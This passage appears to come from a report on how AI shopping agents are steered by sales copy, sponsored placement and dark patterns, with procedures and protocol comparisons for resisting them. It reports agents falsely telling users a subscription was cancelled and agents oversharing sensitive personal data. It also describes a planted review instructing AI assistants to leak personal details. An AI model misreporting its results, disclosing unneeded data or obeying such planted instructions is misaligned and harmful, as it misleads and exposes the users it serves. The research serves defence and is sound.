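*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of 2026 models. It uses nine simulated marketplaces in which exactly one product is best for each request, and runs every task with and without eight common ways of steering shoppers. In the general shop, GPT-5.6-Sol with little reasoning bought the best product every time when nothing steered it. Sponsored placement alone lowered this rate to 63 per cent, a biased ranking alone to 75 per cent, and all eight methods together to 52 per cent. With more reasoning, the model recovered to 90 per cent. GPT-5 and older models had scored zero under the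 same steering, so models have improved quickly.

Steering can still keep an agent from finding the best product in a large catalogue. Given 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best one in 90 per cent of neutral runs and in none of 50 steered runs. In every failure, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. Visibility explains only part of the advantage of a sponsored slot. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into such a slot, agents went from buying it in none of 60 runs to buying it in 48, even though they had visited its page in 45 of the original 60.

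These figures concern placement and presentation in shops, not praise in tool descriptions. For wording, Wang's exploratory result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a closer guide to how a larger recent model behaves. Sonnet chose the tool with sales copy 68 per cent of the time overall, and no single kind of praise had much effect. It was far less swayed than nano, but sellers could still gain a good deal by adding a few adjectives.

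### Remedies compared

In the table below, the figures for paraphrasing come from Sneh and colleagues, and the rest come from Wang. The figures measure two different outcomes, so a 30-point fall in one row is not equivalent to a 30-point rise in another.

| Remedy | Outcome measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Structured fields, with the sales text kept | Picks of the capable tool when a number decides | nano 49% → 75%; mini 89% → 87% |
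| Structured fields, with the sales text removed | Same | nano 49% → 88%; mini 89% → 100% |
| Ordinary prose, with the praise removed | Same | nano 49% → 84%; mini 79% → 100% (two tasks) |
| "Sponsored" label | Picks of the promoted tool | Down 26 to 34 points in four models, 3 in DeepSeek-V3 |
| Three-star "commercial partner" rating | Same | Down 13 to 42 points |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | Same | Down 12 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, no clear change in four others |
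| Paraphrasing a stock sales pitch | Same (fair share 20%) | From 38–89% to 20–38%, across six models |
| Paraphrasing an optimised sales pitch | Same (fair share 20%) | From 34–82% to 27–63%, across six models |

Structured fields present each capability and limit under its own heading, such as "Maximum recipients per message: 500", instead of inside a paragraph. They helped nano a lot, but deleting the praise and otherwise leaving the prose unchanged helped almost as much. Wang made that comparison afterwards from two separate runs, so the small gap between 84 and 88 per cent means little. Fields alone did not help mini; only removing the sales text did. Fields also reduced nano's preference for one place in the list from 71 points to 20.

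Wang concludes that registries have to provide the remedy, because the warning in the agent's instructions failed in four of five models. That seems too pessimistic about what can be done on the agent's side. A warning relies on the model to resist text it has already read, but the agent's builder can also delete that text before the model reads it, without the registry's cooperation. Registries are better placed to check whether the fields are true, which Wang did not test.

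A "Sponsored" label works only if somebody applies it honestly, and even then it can lead agents to avoid good tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the labelled tool only about a third of the time, although it was as good as its rival. Allouah and colleagues found a smaller effect in their mock shop, where the label lowered a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 8 and 9. Sponsored products usually get a better position as well, so the seller may still benefit overall.

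One defence is to have a model paraphrase every tool description in neutral language before the agent chooses. This removed most of the advantage of a crude pitch but left much of the advantage of an optimised one. One plausible reason is that Sneh and colleagues had told the model that optimised the pitches to hide its bias in factual claims, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. Another is that the defence didn't change the tools' names, which also influenced the choice. When the optimising model could adapt its pitches to the defence, the promoted tool's share of DeepSeek's choices rose back from 49 to 60 per cent. Sneh and colleagues also tried to filter out manipulative text by measuring how predictable each description was to a language model, but this failed because the manipulative descriptions read as naturally as the honest ones.

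Shuffling the list is easy, but it mainly helps sellers, by spreading the advantage of first place evenly among them. Each buyer's result still depends on the order drawn. To help the buyer, the agent has to choose more than once, with the tools in different orders, and compare the answers. It should look at each order separately because, as Buecheler and colleagues point out, a model that always takes the first option will split its picks evenly between two products across both orders, which can be mistaken for indifference between them.

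### A procedure for comparing listings

The experiments support each of the following steps, though none of them tests the whole sequence.

1. Before reading any listing, write down what the user needs, with units, and which trade-offs the user has left open. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol tended to favour whichever of two equal preferences the user had mentioned first.
2. Replace the tools' names with neutral labels that imply no ranking, such as colours.
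3. Have a separate model call copy the checkable claims into a table with the same rows for every seller. Where a listing is silent, write "not stated".
4. Discard everything else.
5. Convert the entries into the task's own units, and let ordinary code reject the tools that fail a firm requirement.
6. If a model has to weigh what remains, ask it at least twice, with the sellers in a different order each time. If its pick changes with the order, treat the result as a tie and settle it by a rule the user would accept, such as the lowest total price.

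A claim is checkable if the agent could find out that it is false, or if the user could later hold the seller to it, as with "free cancellation until Tuesday." "Unbeatable value" is not checkable, and neither is a crossed-out price, which may be a false discount and doesn't change what the user pays.

Using code for the early steps lets an agent search a whole catalogue, such as the one of 88 pages, and pass only a handful of options to the model. An agent that looks at too few options misses the best one, as happened with that catalogue. But a model given too many also chooses badly. In the simulated restaurant market, customers of GPT-4o did 4 per cent worse when their agent received a hundred search results instead of three, and customers of Claude Sonnet 4 did 65 per cent worse. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93 per cent of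 the time from lists whose length varied with the request, against 87 per cent when it was always given five tools.

The table should also have a row for the data and access that each tool requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a modest tool was enough, and six of them chose a more powerful one over 30 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did so less than 10 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools much more often after a modest one had failed. In Wang's experiment, praise hardly ever led models to choose tools that required unnecessary data, and the request included an explicit statement that the task needed no personal data. An agent can easily write the same statement in its own notes in the first step.

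### Two hotels in one table

Suppose both invented hotels appear in a registry. The user wants a double room for three nights, arriving on Friday at 3 p.m., and will learn on Tuesday morning whether the trip is going ahead. The first hotel's listing reads: "The city's favourite hotel, chosen by over 10,000 guests. Unbeatable value, with double rooms at $120 a night." The second hotel's reads: "Double rooms at $135 a night, including all mandatory fees. Free cancellation up to 72 hours before arrival."

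Read as they stand, the listings favour the first hotel, which has the lower number, all the praise and perhaps the first place in the list. After steps 1 to 5 the agent has this:

| What the user needs to know | Hotel Green | Hotel Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Room for three nights | 3 × $120 = $360 | 3 × $135 = $405 |
| Mandatory fees | Not stated | Included |
| Last moment to cancel free of charge | Not stated | Tuesday, 3 p.m. |

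Converting the deadline shows that Blue's 72 hours are enough, with a few hours to spare. The price row doesn't yet show which hotel is cheaper, because Green's total is $360 plus an unknown mandatory fee. Green's listed total is $45 lower for three nights, so Green is cheaper only if the fee is below $15 a night. The agent needs to ask Green what the fee is. An honest answer would be $25 a night, which makes Blue $30 cheaper for the stay. If Green doesn't answer, the agent at least knows that it is comparing a full price with a partial one.

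Here the agent can choose between the two hotels by arithmetic, without asking the model to compare them. If the user also cared about, say, a quiet street, the model would have to compare them, and the agent should ask it twice, once with Green in the first column and once with Blue.

### Does sales language carry honest information?

The fourth step may discard useful evidence. A good hotel has more to boast about than a bad one, "best-selling" may be true, and a seller who takes care over a description may also take care over the rooms. Buecheler and colleagues partly agree, saying that when a phrase has some content, its price reflects both the information and the presentation. GPT-4o also gave more weight to relevant endorsements. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth about 2 per cent on a coffee machine, while an endorsement by experts in the right field was worth 22 per cent.

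One experiment tested the effect of wording alone by describing the same return rate in two ways. One product carried the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o still chose the first when it cost up to 22 per cent more. Claude Sonnet accepted a premium of about 8 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted none. In a smaller test on one product, twelve truthful rewrites of the same description were worth premiums of 2 to 8 per cent. Wording that adds no information can therefore affect these models' choices, although the size of the effect varies a great deal between them.

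The objection is stronger against Wang's experiment. Wang's competing tools were equal by design, so the results can't show whether praise and quality go together in real registries. They may do so today. But there is an economic reason to expect that the link will not last, which Wang sets out in a simple model. Suppose each tool has a certain pull on the agent, its chance of selection is its share of the total pull, and praise multiplies a tool's pull by κ. With two equal tools, a seller who praises alone wins this share of the calls:

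κ / (κ + 1)

For nano, Wang estimates κ at about 23, so a seller who praises its tool when the other doesn't gets 23/24 of the traffic, or 96 per cent. If both praise their tools, each gets half. A seller who then stops falls to 1/24, or about 4 per cent, so neither will stop. Praise remains worthwhile as long as it costs less than (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the value of half the traffic, which is 92 per cent for nano. Adjectives cost almost nothing, so bad sellers can use them as easily as good ones. Once sellers learn that agents respond to praise, agents will be able to infer little about a tool from the praise in its listing.

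The argument does not apply to claims that a seller can't easily make falsely. A promise of a refund costs a bad hotel more than a good one, and an agent can check a named award with the body that gives it. The agent needs to check because a restaurant in the Microsoft simulation could claim a place in the Michelin guide just by typing it. The agent should include the first hotel's "over 10,000 guests" in the table if a booking site that records the stays publishes the number, and leave it out if the hotel is the only source.

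## Getting through purchase steps built to mislead

After an agent picks a hotel, it still has to complete the booking steps, which the hotel designs. A step may add breakfast to the bill, start a countdown or require the guest to join a loyalty club. Websites used such dark patterns on people long before agents began to shop, so most of the evidence comes from agents that click through web pages.

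The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and began collecting examples. In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites and sorted dark patterns into seven categories, which researchers later adapted for experiments on agents. A 2024 review by consumer-protection authorities, cited in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76 per cent of the websites and apps examined.

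### Two experiments from 2025

In a study first released in October 2025, Ersoy and colleagues built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. Six agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted 88 pairings of a task with one dark pattern, three times each. On average, they fell for the pattern 41 per cent of the time.

That average combines agents with very different results. Skyvern and Browser Use, which were among the best at completing tasks, fell for the pattern 72 and 69 per cent of the time. Agent-E fell for it 12 per cent of the time, but it also failed about 70 per cent of its tasks, and an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy the warranty hidden there. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which the weaker agents failed the task and escaped the pattern. In most of them, the agent stalled or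 failed before the pattern could take effect.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, 600 on websites they generated and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each generated task had a control page without the dark pattern. They scored separately whether the agent reached the result the user wanted, even if it picked up an unwanted extra on the way, and whether the pattern worked. On the control pages, every agent succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. With the patterns present, success fell to between 20 and 37 per cent, and the patterns worked 60 to 79 per cent of the time. The tasks were otherwise the same, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. On the copies of real websites, which had no control version, the patterns worked 55 to 71 per cent of the time.

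Cuvin and colleagues also gave the tasks to 200 people, without warning them about dark patterns. The patterns worked on them 31 per cent of the time on the generated sites and 33 per cent on the real ones. The participants took under two minutes on a typical task and spent none of their own money, so real shoppers may be more careful, which would make the gap between people and agents even wider.

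Both experiments used models that have since been superseded, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so their rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would be misled. The experiments are more useful for showing which patterns mislead agents and why.

### How each kind of trick works on an agent

These are the rates at which the patterns worked on the generated websites tested by Cuvin and colleagues:

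| Pattern | People | Six agents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, including preselected extras | 55% | 50–86% |
| Obstruction | 44% | 86–100% |
| Forced action | 34% | 46–72% |
| Misdirection, such as trick questions | 23% | 47–66% |
| Urgency | 23% | 50–88% |
| Social proof, such as claims of popularity | 18% | 60–94% |

**Sneaking** means adding a cost or commitment without clear consent. It works on people because their attention is limited. An agent usually has the whole text of the page, but it may stick with the first price it sees. Li and colleagues tested this with a shop whose search results showed the price of a product's basic version. The price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product's page. GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller sibling of GPT-5.6-Sol, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs, and all 35 times it bought the product with the delayed price. The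 invented hotel's $25 fee would exploit the same weakness.

**Preselection** works on people through inertia, and it works similarly on agents, which tend to fill in the fields their task mentions and leave the rest alone. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models making bookings through structured calls. If an agent left out the add-on field, the seller's selection stayed in place. When the user did not want the extra, preselecting it led to an unwanted purchase in 11 per cent of bookings, compared with none when it was not preselected. When the user did want it, preselection cut the share of bookings without the extra from 40 to 22 per cent. Some agents evidently accept whatever the form already contains, whether or not it suits the user.

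**Obstruction** adds work to choices the seller doesn't want the customer to make. An agent doesn't tire of the extra steps as people do, but it may still take the shortest route to the end of its task, and every added step is another chance to go wrong. Obstruction was the most effective class in the table, though Cuvin and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps, which left little room for detours. In Li and colleagues' test, which allowed 250 steps, obstruction alone lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of buying the best product only from 100 to 95 per cent. Effort can still deter agents when it has a stated cost. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a McGill University test of eight models, which chose the lowest unit price less often when the instruction was vague and the researchers charged them an artificial cost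 for inspecting product details.

**False urgency**, such as a countdown, makes people afraid of missing out, but an agent may take it as information about the product. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, a pop-up urged the visitor to buy "Air Fryer B" before it disappeared forever. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as ordinary marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a large budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later considered whether the promotion suggested a worthwhile product, and bought Air Fryer B.

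Urgency cues seem to have much less effect in newer tests. Scarcity and popularity cues together lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's performance by less than 2 percentage points. In Liu's experiment, a fake scarcity banner with a countdown raised bookings of an overpriced option only from 11 to 14 per cent. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight promotional tactics on four models and found that scarcity cues had inconsistent or negative effects.

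**Forced action** means demanding something unrelated before the customer can continue, such as opening an account. People comply because they want what comes next, and agents probably comply for much the same reason. Agents also seem to treat some optional requests as compulsory. When Liu added two unnecessary fields to a booking form, marked "recommended" but able to be left blank, the share of bookings in which the agent sent an unneeded personal detail rose from 2 to 58 per cent. In 24 per cent of bookings, the agent sent something sensitive, such as a Social Security number or a health condition.

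### Are more capable models safer?

The 2025 results suggested that more capable models are not better at resisting misleading patterns. Cuvin and colleagues found that the patterns worked about 40 per cent of the time on the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model and 74 per cent on the largest. Part of that increase may only reflect the largest model's greater skill, since it completed 39 per cent of its tasks and the smallest completed 12 per cent. But giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason also raised the rate, from about 38 to 71 per cent, and the air fryer example shows how longer reasoning can do harm.

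Newer results mostly suggest the opposite. More reasoning helped GPT-5.6-Sol a great deal in the test by Li and colleagues, and Liu found that larger models generally acted more faithfully in both model families that included several sizes. But the experiments measure slightly different things. Li and colleagues count purchases of the best product, which a weak model misses even without manipulation.

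Recent models are still far from safe. Across five model families, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3, agents bought the best product in 79 per cent of neutral runs but only 17 per cent of runs with all eight steering methods. The share of purchases that went to the six products the shop promoted rose from 1 to 63 per cent, and to 92 per cent with Grok 4.3. The shop did this without stating anything false. Several of these models already have successors, so the newest agents may do better than even these did.

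### Why a finished task proves little

When Ersoy and colleagues switched on a single misleading pattern, Browser Use completed about 60 per cent of its tasks, but it fell for the pattern in more than three-quarters of those it completed. A test that checked only whether the agent bought the right water bottle would count a purchase as a success even if it included an unwanted warranty. A test that checked only the room would likewise pass the booking at the invented hotel, where the guest has the right room but a bill for $435.

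Counting only how often an agent is tricked is no better. GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest model in its family, bought a promoted product in only 13 per cent of steered runs, but it never bought the best one. An evaluation should measure the share of runs in which the agent both completed the task and avoided the pattern. By that measure, the six agents that Ersoy and colleagues tested were much closer together than you would expect from their separate scores. Browser Use did both in 14 per cent of runs, and Agent-E, which had seemed much weaker, did both in 22 per cent.

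Checking the result is safer than relying on the agent's own report. Liu had the same 17 models try to cancel subscriptions while the platform put guilt-inducing text, a discount, an offer to pause and an exit survey in the way. In 440 runs the agent failed to cancel, and in 184 of these it told the user that it had succeeded, so the user would have kept paying without knowing it. Some of these agents had stopped at the survey or accepted the pause.

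### Noticing a trick and going along with it

Cuvin and colleagues tried a defence in which the agent's instructions explained dark patterns, gave examples and told it to avoid them. While buying a 3D printer, one agent with these instructions noticed that the shop had preselected express shipping for almost ten dollars. It remarked that this was expensive but went on to the checkout.

Another agent encountered a form question about whether it would "oppose not allowing" the site to pass personal data to other companies. It recognised the double negative as deceptive and worked out that the phrase means "allow". It still answered yes, although it did not want to allow the data to be shared.

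These agents made different mistakes. The second noticed the trick but got the logic wrong. The first understood the situation, but nothing in its design made it act on what it noticed. Once an agent has written that shipping is expensive, the remark is one piece of text among many, and checkout is still the next step toward the user's goal. Removing the charge would be an extra step that nobody explicitly asked for. This is only a plausible reading, because an agent's written reasoning may not show what determined its choice.

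Warnings therefore offer only limited protection. The instructions lowered the patterns' average success rate from 75 to 63 per cent. A second model that looked for dark patterns on each page and pointed them out to the agent lowered it to 46 per cent. When Cuvin and colleagues tested such detectors separately, the detectors found the pattern at some point in 63 to 73 per cent of tasks. If they did as well when protecting an agent, they missed the pattern in 27 to 37 per cent of tasks, which is too few to account for all of the 46 per cent. In a small test with two scenarios, Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly which pattern to expect and how to avoid it, and the agents still fell for it 43 per cent of the time.

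### A procedure for the purchase steps

Building the checks into the agent's process works better than describing them in its instructions. Li and colleagues had the agent turn the user's request into a fixed record before it opened the shop. They also gave it a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough and whether a missing or conflicting fact could change its choice. In the general shop, this raised the rate at which GPT-5.6-Terra bought the best product from 12 to 67 per cent. Giving the same advice only as instructions raised the rate to 30 per cent, though the agent took nearly as many steps as with the tools. Smaller models may not manage the checks at all. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4 per cent with the same tools.

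The following procedure applies the same idea to a booking or subscription. The experiments support its parts, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before the first step, record what the user wants, the highest total price, the extras the user has asked for and the personal details the task requires. Include anything the user refuses in advance. Only the user may change this record.
2. After every step, compare the basket with the record: the items, the total, any repeated charges and the personal details sent so far. Ordinary code can do most of this.
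3. Reverse every preselected option the user did not ask for, then read the basket again to make sure the change took effect.
4. If the seller demands something that is not in the record, look for a way to continue without it. If there is none, stop and ask the user.
5. Tell the user only what the seller's last page or reply confirms.

Liu's cancellation test shows how much recording a user's refusals can matter. Agents received the same request to cancel, with or without a sentence ruling out offers. With the sentence, no agent accepted a discount or a pause in 1,343 obstructed runs. Without it, agents accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 runs, nearly all of them with three of the models.

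An agent can follow the fourth step without asking so often that it is hardly worth having. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that asked only when the user's instructions required it, and it handled every booking correctly without one unnecessary question. A version that asked before every step was just as accurate but asked about two unnecessary questions per booking. The best language model handled 82 per cent of bookings correctly. The comparison favours the rule-based agent, because it had a list linking users' phrases to product features, and no real shop supplies one. But the results show that few questions are required. Language models often skip even those. In 22 per cent of ordinary bookings, with no added pressure, they sent a detail that the user had asked to approve first. It is safer to have code withhold such details until the user agrees.

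Suppose the invented hotel makes its booking steps more misleading. `select_room` now has a breakfast input that defaults to "yes" and adds $12 a day, and its reply includes an instruction for agents to call a new tool, `join_club`, before they book. The user has set a total limit of $420 and asked for no extras.

| Call | Hotel's reply | Comparison with the record | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
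| `search_rooms` | $120 a night | Within the limit so far | Continue |
| `select_room` | $396 with breakfast | Under $420, but the user asked for no extras | Call again with breakfast set to "no" |
| `select_room` | $360; join the club before booking | The user never asked for a membership | Don't join; ask the user if there is no other way to book |
| `book_room` | $435 charged | $15 over the limit | Report the overcharge |

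A price limit alone would not have caught the breakfast, because $396 is under the $420 limit. The last row shows a weakness in checking after every step, since the agent sees the fee only after the hotel has charged the card. The agent needs the full total before any call that can spend money, and a seller's refusal to give one is a reason to stop.

### From web pages to tool calls

Tools have no bright buttons or faint grey links, so some visual tricks don't work in them. Cuvin and colleagues tested one model, GLM-4.5V, with screenshots and with only a text outline of each page. The misleading designs worked 65 per cent of the time with screenshots and 45 per cent without them, while the model completed tasks at a similar rate. Much of the manipulation must therefore come from the wording and the order of the steps, which a seller can reproduce in tools. None of these experiments used a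 real seller's tools, so nobody knows how often sellers do this.

Clear tool descriptions may also remove the accidental protection that a confusing interface gives. Ersoy and colleagues made a subscription pop-up harder for agents to interpret, for example by replacing its button text with pictures of the text. Some agents then completed fewer tasks but also fell for the pop-up less often. An agent will seldom misunderstand a tool named `join_club`, so it is more likely to join successfully.

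Of the methods used to mislead human shoppers, default values carry over most directly to agents. An agent can guard against them by sending an explicit value for every optional input that affects what the user buys or pays. Code can list these inputs from the schema before the call. If the seller's server applies a default that the schema does not mention, the agent can discover it only from a reply or the bill.

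Hiding optional inputs from the model protects personal data. When Liu filtered out optional form fields, along with banners, promotional labels and reviews, the share of bookings with unnecessary disclosures fell from 9 per cent to almost zero in one model and from 10 to 3 per cent in another. Overall success rose by only 4 or 5 points. A builder who copies this filter should apply it only to requests for data, because the model can't decline a preselected paid extra if the filter hides it.

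The seller's replies can also steer the agent. Some of Liu's listings carried a review with an instruction for AI assistants to put two personal details in the booking notes. The provider received at least one of those details in 41 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.7 per cent without the review. A seller could put a similar instruction in the reply from `select_room`, and an agent might mistake it for part of the booking process.

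A demand for a follow-up tool call is harder to judge, because many such calls are legitimate. The agent should check which item in the user's record the call serves. A hotel can't book a room until the agent has selected one, so that call serves the user's request for a room. Joining a club serves nothing the user asked for, even if the hotel's software won't continue without it.

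## Finding what the interface leaves out

The invented hotel offers tools for searching, selecting and booking, but none for cancelling. An agent can read all three descriptions closely and miss the gap, because each one describes something the hotel does offer. In a smaller example from TinyFish, the category input of a shop's `searchProducts` tool accepts only "all", "clothing", "electronics" and "books". The shop may have fifty categories, including one for clearance goods, but the agent can't learn this from the tool. The value "all" makes the gap harder to suspect, because an agent may assume that the other three values cover the whole shop.

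An omission, unlike a false statement, gives the agent nothing to test. The agent's model plans by choosing among the tools it has received, so if a hotel leaves out a cancellation tool, cancelling is unlikely to come up until the user wants to cancel, after the hotel has the money. The agent therefore needs its own expectations of what a seller should offer, which it can get from a checklist, from other descriptions of the same service, and from considering why a seller would leave something out.

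### What tool descriptions leave out

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers and had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the tools' descriptions with their code. Many of the problems it found were omissions:

| Missing from the description | Cases |
|---|---|
| What the tool returns | 3,093 |
| When to use the tool | 2,972 |
| What an input means | 1,285 |
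| Something the code does | 931 |
| Side effects | 773 |

These counts are rough because a small model detected the faults, and the paper treats some counts as numbers of servers and others as numbers of tools. The sample is also mostly open-source projects by independent developers, who have less reason than a shop to hide anything. Wang and colleagues attribute the faults to a habit of writing the code first and the description last.

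The most common omission in the table, a description of what the tool returns, is also important to a buyer. If `book_room` has no such description, the agent can't tell in advance whether it will get back a quote or a receipt.

The method compares descriptions with code, so it can't detect a tool that nobody wrote. The hotel's missing cancellation tool, for example, would not add a case to the table.

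Sellers lose only a little business by leaving information out. In a further test, GPT-4o-mini picked tools with complete information 5.9 percentage points more often than tools without it. Explaining clearly what a tool is for made a bigger difference, 11.6 points.

### A checklist, and what the protocols require

Almost any purchase should come with five things: the full price, a way to correct mistakes, a way to cancel, a way to get a refund, and a person to contact. An agent can start with this list and look for each item among the seller's tools. It also matters whether an item is available before or after payment, as the two main checkout protocols show. The details below come from the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* reference (30 January 2026 version) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)'s *Checkout Capability*.

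| The buyer needs | Agentic Commerce Protocol | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | Compulsory list of totals in each checkout reply | Compulsory, with exactly one grand total |
| Correction | Update call, before purchase only | Update call, before purchase only |
| Cancellation after payment | No call for it in the checkout | No call for it in the checkout |
| Refund terms | Optional link to a return policy | Recommended link to a refund policy |
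| Human contact | Optional link; optional support details with the order | No standard contact link; the seller may add one |

Both protocols have a call named "cancel", but it only abandons a checkout that the buyer has not completed. An agent that checked only the names of calls would wrongly record that it could cancel the purchase. The checklist should therefore say "cancel after payment", and the agent should read what each call does before ticking any item.

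Both protocols also require a list of links without requiring any particular link. One of UCP's examples, a checkout for nut butter, contains an empty list. UCP's *Schema Reference* adds a field for return and refund terms, which would spare the agent from reading a policy page, but sellers don't have to fill it in.

OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, which sets out how merchants sell inside ChatGPT, follows the same pattern. Merchants must include the items, taxes, fees and totals in every reply. After the sale, they must report any refunds they have issued, but the specification has no call that a buyer's agent could use to request one. It describes the call for cancelling a checkout as optional in one place and as one of five required endpoints in another. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* tells merchants to check before launch that their links to terms of service and a privacy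 policy work.

The protocols set strict rules for the price but leave most of what happens after payment to the seller. That is reasonable for a checkout standard, which is meant to complete sales, but a seller can follow the rules fully and still fail half the checklist. Compliance therefore does not show that buyers can get their money back.

UCP specifies even less for hotels. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* about UCP for lodging lists checking availability, previewing a booking and completing it among the first version's functions, but not cancelling. Google says that the hotel's own terms apply, and that guests see and must accept them while booking. According to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*, a council that includes Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott has existed since August 2026 to work on lodging, and the hotel specification was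 still in development. The trade site Hospitality Net's *Hotels in the cart* asks whether hotels' complicated cancellation rules can survive in a protocol shaped by retail.

If the format a hotel uses has no cancellation call, an agent can't infer anything about that particular hotel from the lack of one. The agent can use the checklist to find what is missing, but it needs other evidence to find out why.

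### Comparing the tools with the page people see

The seller's ordinary website is usually the most direct evidence of what the interface leaves out. An agent can open it, list what a human customer can do there, and compare that list with what the tools do. It should check the account menu, help pages and footer as well as the booking form, because sellers seldom put the cancel button next to the buy button. It should then read the published terms, which may describe options that have no button, such as cancelling by telephone.

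If people can cancel on the page but agents have no tool for it, the user can still cancel by hand. If neither the page nor the tools mention cancelling, the seller may not allow it. Some tools also have no counterpart on the page. In interim comments on WebMCP on 26 October 2026, W3C TAG warned that users might not know which tools a site offers unless they ask the agent. An agent should be cautious with a tool that isn't on the page, because no human customer has had the chance to complain about it.

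An agent can make a third comparison, with rival sellers. If four hotels out of five offer a cancellation tool, the fifth stands out. Shopify makes such comparisons easier because it supplies the same software to many shops. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts, listed their tools in the W3C discussion, including tools for managing orders and searching the shop's policies. If a Shopify store lacks these, somebody may well have removed them. Comparing rivals fails when a whole trade leaves out the same thing, as hotels may while their protocol has no cancellation call.

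Reading pages is slow, and tools exist partly to avoid it. An agent can reduce the time spent by making the comparison once per seller, storing the tool list, and repeating the comparison only when the list or the terms change. Idan Levin, whose company publishes a WebMCP benchmark, pointed out in the same discussion that reading pages also exposes the agent to more text that could contain hidden instructions. It is safer to have a separate model call, with no access to payment or personal data, extract the list of actions from the page.

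### WebKit's case against describing actions twice

All of this checking is necessary because the site describes its actions once for people and again for agents. WebKit's engineers think one description should serve both. In their objection of June 2026, written by Mike Wyrzykowski, they point out that HTML and ARIA, a set of labels used mainly by screen readers, already tell software that one thing on the page is a button and another is a date field. When an agent can't work out how to use a site, they call this "a gap in the page's own semantics" (quoted on hidde.blog). Fixing the labels helps people who use screen readers as well as agents, while writing a separate tool helps only agents.

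WebKit's reasoning, in the part of the comment Grigsby quotes, is that an agent working for a user is like assistive technology. WebKit argues that the agent should operate the site as the user would, and that the site should not treat it differently.

The argument is stronger for a buyer than WebKit makes it. If a hotel removes the cancel button from its page, some guests will complain, but probably nobody will if it leaves cancellation out of a list that only agents read. In *Concerns about coherent user-agent experience*, a developer with a background in web accessibility warns that sites will easily neglect to keep the capabilities they offer agents in line with those on the page, as they already neglect disabled users even when they mean well.

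Providing tools for agents can also make the shop's page less reliable. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) points out that the `addToCart` tool in WebMCP's own documentation contacts the shop's server directly, bypassing the page. If the page's button is broken for someone using a keyboard, the agent's purchase still succeeds and the shop loses a sign that something is wrong. Once most sales come through agents, the shop has little reason to maintain the page. An agent that checks the page for what the tools omit would then be relying on outdated information.

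### The case for WebMCP

WebMCP's developers reply that better labels would not be enough. In a comment of 6 August, Farolino (2026) argued that the large AI companies have independently settled on tool calls, and that their agents struggle more with ordinary pages. Google and Microsoft found that their own browser assistants worked far better with WebMCP. Farolino also cited tests by independent developers in which tools used three to eight times fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, and ran four to five times faster. Another of Farolino's examples was Apple, which develops WebKit. Siri's AI controls Mac applications only through App Intents, a system much like WebMCP, even though Mac applications are known to be accessible and well labelled.

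Weiss also objected that shops need tools for so many different actions that nobody could define HTML elements for all of them in advance. And if HTML did become rich enough to describe any action, with its inputs and side effects, it would, as Levin argued, be the same tool layer in another place.

Page labels describe individual controls rather than the tasks users want to complete. An agent can learn from the labels that a page has a date picker and a box for the number of passengers, but neither is labelled "book Berlin to Amsterdam for one adult and two infants". *WebMCP's open question* makes this point even though it agrees with much of WebKit's position. It also mentions Léonie Watson, the chair of W3C's board, who uses a screen reader and has described an assistant that lets her shop for clothes by voice, almost the only way she has been able to do so independently. Labels shared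 by people and agents would not guarantee completeness either, because some sites hide the cancel button from people too.

But the developers' evidence covers speed, cost and accuracy, not whether tool lists are complete, so it doesn't address WebKit's complaint as it applies to buyers.

WebMCP's declarative interface offers a middle route. *Declarative API* (Klepper, 2026) explains that a developer adds a name and description to an ordinary web form, and the browser turns the form's fields into the tool's inputs. Because the inputs come from the form, they can't diverge from it. A site can still leave forms out, and TinyFish notes that a site with twelve forms may label only three. But the browser can detect all twelve, so it could report to the agent how many the site has left out.

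Few developers register tools declaratively. Farolino counted about 172 million registrations of JavaScript tools during Chrome's trial, and about 20,000 declarative ones. The minutes of a meeting the day before record a couple of million declarative registrations, but even that would be only about 1 per cent of the total. *WebMCP's open question* suggests requiring each JavaScript tool to point to a working control on the page. This would make the comparison almost automatic, because any control without a tool would be easy to spot. The W3C reviewers had not agreed on an overall position by late October.

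### What a seller's silence implies

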